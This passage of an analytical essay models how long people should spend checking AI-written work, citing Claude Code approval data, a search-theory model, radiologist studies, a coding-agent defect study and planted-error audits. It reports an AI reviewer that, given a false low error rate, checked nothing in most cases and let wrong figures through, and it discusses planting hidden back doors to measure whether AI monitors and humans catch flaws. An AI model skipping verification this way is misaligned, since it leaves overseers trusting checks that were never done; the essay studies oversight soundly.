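Of the respondents, 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% said they paid less once an agent had proved reliable. Both adjustments are in the direction the square-root rule recommends. Some interviewees also said they checked less under time pressure, which would be reasonable if their time had become more valuable elsewhere. One who had three hours to deliver some work read none of the code and only tested whether it ran. But these are people's own accounts, and nobody measured how often they checked or how often their agents failed, so we can't calculate whether anyone adjusted by the right amount.

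Product records show part of what users did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, when it still asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

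Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the count omits checks in which a user looks at the agent's work, finds nothing wrong and leaves it running. Interruptions might also have risen because more errors got past the approval stage, or because experienced users set harder tasks. 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To estimate a user's checking interval, an investigator would need a record of when the user looked, including the times they found nothing wrong.

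Approving every step can be the most cautious method only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. An ideal reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's model of a tired reviewer assumed a similar decline, but its reviewer started out perfect.

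The company used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had little to lose by approving a bad command, so people may take more care with their own files. Even so, if 86% of checks miss the problem, checking more often is a poor remedy. The earlier formula for fallible checks would shorten the best interval to about a quarter of its normal length, but these users already faced a request at almost every action.

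Users scrutinized plans, which the agent presents before it starts work, much more than single actions. They rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Some of those rejections probably happened because users changed their minds, not because the plan had an error. But a plan is also a good place for a check under the step-based model, because the check can catch the earliest mistakes before the agent has done any work it would have to redo.

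## An AI-written draft: how thoroughly to check it

Every check so far has taken a fixed amount of time. But someone checking an AI-written financial brief has to decide how long to spend, from a minute skimming it to half an hour comparing each figure with its source. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out the best length for this check, using a theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

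### The search law

The Navy wanted to find things at sea, such as submarines, that could be anywhere in a large region. Koopman (1957) is the last of three papers that brought the theory into the open literature, and Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives its basic law. Suppose each minute of search covers a fraction 1/κ of the region, at places unrelated to where the searcher has already looked. If the target is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

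1 − exp(−V/κ)

This is 63% after κ minutes and 86% after 2κ. It never reaches 100%, because the searcher spends a growing share of the time on places already covered. Engler calls random search a conservative but realistic assumption, since navigation errors make even a planned search partly random.

Lijo applies the law to a person looking for a defect in a draft, where κ is the average time to find a defect that is there. People searching images roughly follow this law. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, 28 people looked for targets in images, and an exponential curve fitted their search times well (R² = 0.946). After about the first 53 seconds, the fitted share of targets still unfound halved about every two minutes. The time to find errors in a report may not follow the same curve, because the reader has to compare each figure with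 something else.

### When to stop looking

Suppose a draft has a defect with probability q. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes later, often of somebody else's time. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft has a defect the reader hasn't found is q·exp(−V/κ). The reader finds such a defect at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves D − R minutes. It is therefore worth continuing for as long as

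q·exp(−V/κ) · (D − R)/κ > 1

At the start V is zero, so checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold:

q* = κ/(D − R)

If q is above q*, the best checking time is

V = κ·ln(q/q*)

In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find a defect and ten to repair it, and a missed defect costs ten hours (κ = 5, R = 10, D = 600). The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. These are the best checking times for AI models with different error rates:

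| Drafts with a defect (q) | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Drafts with a missed defect | Expected cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

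The cost in the last column includes checking, repairs and missed defects. Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as q stays above the threshold.

Surprisingly, the fourth column shows that a better model doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with a defect until the error rate falls below the threshold. Above the threshold, a better model only saves time, because the reader always stops once the chance of an undiscovered defect has fallen to 0.85%, and a better model's drafts start closer to that level.

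As the model improves, the share of defects caught falls from 97% to 15%, even though the reader follows the best policy throughout. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove complacency here, just as it didn't in the flight simulator.

While the model still needs checking, an organisation can reduce missed defects by making defects easier to find, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold halves to 0.42%. With a 10% error rate, the reader then misses half as many defects and checks for about 8 minutes instead of 12.

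These results depend on Lijo's simplifying assumptions that each draft has at most one important defect and that the reader always spends the full V minutes, even after finding it. If the reader instead stops at the first defect, the best rule is to keep checking until the estimated chance that the draft has a defect falls to the threshold, as with a threshold policy for a deteriorating structure. Under this rule, slightly more defects get through when the model is better. The reader misses a defect in 0.60% of drafts when q is 30% and in 0.84% when q is 2%.

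The model also leaves out false alarms. Pollock (1964), in *Sequential Search and Detection*, included them in a search for a target that might not exist. After each reading, the searcher either decides whether the target is present or takes another reading. Pollock used dynamic programming to find the rule with the lowest expected loss.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

Suppose the reader thinks the model is m times as reliable as it is. If q is high enough that the reader still does some checking, Lijo shows that the mistake multiplies missed defects by m and adds this much to the expected total cost per draft:

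κ(m − 1 − ln m)

With a true error rate of 10% and m = 10, the reader checks for less than a minute instead of 12. This saves about 12 minutes of working time, including time not spent on repairs. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with a defect, and the total loss rises from 18.3 minutes to 51.8.

The opposite mistake, underestimating the model's reliability by a factor of ten, adds only 7 minutes. Under the square-root rule, tenfold errors in either direction add the same amount. Here they differ because extra checking time grows only with the logarithm of m, while missed defects grow in proportion to m. Overestimating reliability by a factor of two adds only 1.5 minutes, or 8%, and underestimating it by the same factor adds about 1 minute.

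The exact costs depend on the exponential search law. But Lijo proves that, for any search law, a reader who trusts the model too much checks for at most as long as one who knows the true error rate, and misses at least as many defects.

Work that is faster but worse doesn't prove that someone trusted the AI too much, because they may have had little to lose from a mistake. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a task that it handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, while those without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Using the AI was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer was worth less than about 47 minutes of work. That may well have been true for the participants, since no client was waiting for the answer.

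The same conflict can arise at work. If the organisation loses 600 minutes to a missed defect but the reader bears only 60 of them, the reader's own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. With a model that errs 10% of the time, that reader gains nothing by checking, and the organisation gets about 12 times as many defective drafts as it should. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this gap between a worker's interests and an employer's. In its model, the worker does the task by hand, delegates it to AI and verifies the result, or delegates without verifying. A tiny difference in how well two workers can verify may lead them to choose differently. The worse verifier may stop checking altogether, which is rational for that worker but bad for the employer.

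### The price of knowing the error rate

A reader who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate q is below the threshold q*. If someone audits k drafts thoroughly, the chance of finding no defects is (1 − q)ᵏ. To rule out an error rate of 0.85% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which takes 352 clean audits. In general, the number is about 3/q*.

Under the same search law, an audit that finds 99% of defects takes 23 minutes, so 352 audits take about 135 hours. The result also applies only to the kind of task audited. A model good enough to leave unchecked will often fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance that all 352 drafts will be clean is only 17%.

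But 95% confidence is a convention, and the costs in Lijo's model don't require it. For any fixed checking time, the expected cost rises in proportion to q, so a reader who is unsure of q needs only its average value. For a reader who starts out thinking that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, that average is 1/(k + 2) after k clean audits. It falls to the threshold after 116 audits, about a third of Lijo's 352. Lijo's figure is therefore a cautious standard for an organisation that has to justify its decision to others, and a reader who stops checking sooner is not necessarily complacent.

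Using the average error rate also gives the right amount of caution. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the reader should check as though it were 5.5%. That takes about nine minutes, which is much closer to the best time for 10% than for 1%.

### AI reviewers with true and false error rates

Lijo tested part of the theory on AI reviewers and collected no data on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model, reviewed briefs that gave three figures for each of three companies. Lijo planted one error in some briefs, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, and left the others correct. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and it was better than no check if more than 27/600, or 4.5%,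 of briefs contained an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. This resembles the all-or-nothing policy for ten-second faults in the flight simulator, but here a partial check would have been better near the error rate at which the reviewer switched. A single lookup caught about a third of planted errors. At a 5% error rate, the expected loss is 30 minutes with no lookups, 27 with nine and about 23 with one.

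Lijo then used drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the stated time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of losses from missed errors. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% rate was unverified but then checked nothing.

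The reviewer missed all of these errors because it looked up too few lines. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. The experiment could not test whether missed errors stay constant as a model improves, because the search law assumes that a check can never be complete, and here nine lookups always found the error.

There is some comparable evidence about people. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, analyses two studies by Reed and colleagues in which radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The researchers said in advance that 30%, 50% or 73% were abnormal. These are the average times that the radiologists spent on the normal X-rays:

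| Stated share of abnormal X-rays | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 14.9 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 73% | 17.1 seconds | 18.3 seconds |

The radiologists therefore looked for longer when they expected to find more, as they should under the theory, and their average times rose gradually. Fanshawe calculated that the times were consistent with stopping once the chance of an abnormality fell to just under 20%. That calculation assumes that they searched systematically and never covered the same place twice, and three averages per study are a weak test of it.

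### People who check without finding the defect

Lijo's reviewer missed errors because it didn't look, but Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people often miss defects even when they do look. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

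The researchers traced what happened in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 in all, or 39%.

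One task was to add up each member's charges at a gym, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could have rerun the example supplied with the task any number of times without finding the error. A single test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should have been zero.

Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't prove that looking for longer would have helped, because the 10.8 minutes includes time spent fixing the defect.

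Lijo's search law assumes that anyone who keeps looking will eventually find the defect. We can relax this by supposing that the reader's method can expose only a share a of defects. The derivation is not Lijo's. The best checking time becomes κ·ln(aq/q*), and the share of drafts with a missed defect becomes

(1 − a)q + q*

as long as checking is still worthwhile. If the method can expose half of all defects, a reader facing a 10% error rate should check for about nine minutes and will miss a defect in 5.8% of drafts. With a 3% error rate, the figure falls to 2.3%. So a better model does reduce missed defects when the reader's method can't expose all of them. The reader should also spend less time on a weak method, and would gain more from finding a better one.

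The second-round results fit this account. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although the share who did extra checking stayed at about 91%. More of them tested the right things and understood the results. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, those participants gave far too much weight to a single success, since one correct result should hardly change an estimate of the error rate.

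We can't say whether the participants spent too little time checking, because the study didn't assign a value to their time or to the harm from a missed defect. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to justify more effort. But spending several minutes on checks that could not expose the likely defects is easier to criticise, because a better check might have taken no longer.

### Planted errors

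An organisation can measure how well people check by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Anthropic did this when it showed the dangerous commands to its paid testers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that both their AI monitors and their human reviewers miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of correct outputs.

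Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call a missed planted error direct evidence of degraded judgement and suggest that it could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But in Lijo's model, even a reader who checks for the best length of time misses 28% of defects when 3% of drafts have one, and 85% when 1% do. One miss therefore proves very little, and a supervisor should compare a reader's catch rate with the rate that the best checking time would give for that kind of work. Even with 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

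A catch rate can also help estimate the model's error rate with less work than hundreds of thorough audits. If reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and find real ones in 3 of 100 drafts, about 5 of the 100 probably had a real error. This works only if planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with fewer deletions would have made the systems look better, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

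Planting errors can also change the behaviour it measures. *No stone unturned* cites earlier findings that people inspect objects more quickly when targets are rare, and Fanshawe notes that adding artificial targets can make searchers more vigilant. That helps if people were checking too little, but it can also make them check too much. Suppose a model errs in 1% of drafts and a manager plants errors in another 5%. If readers treat planted errors as seriously as real ones, they will check each draft for about ten minutes instead of one. They will miss fewer real defects, but the total loss per draft will rise from 5.9 minutes to 10.7.

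Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to evaluate staff. Reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors instead of looking for real ones.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) instead suggests recording the real defects in AI-generated work and whether someone found each one during review or only later. This avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic, but the records omit defects that nobody has found yet. A team that rarely rechecks finished work could therefore appear to have excellent reviewers.
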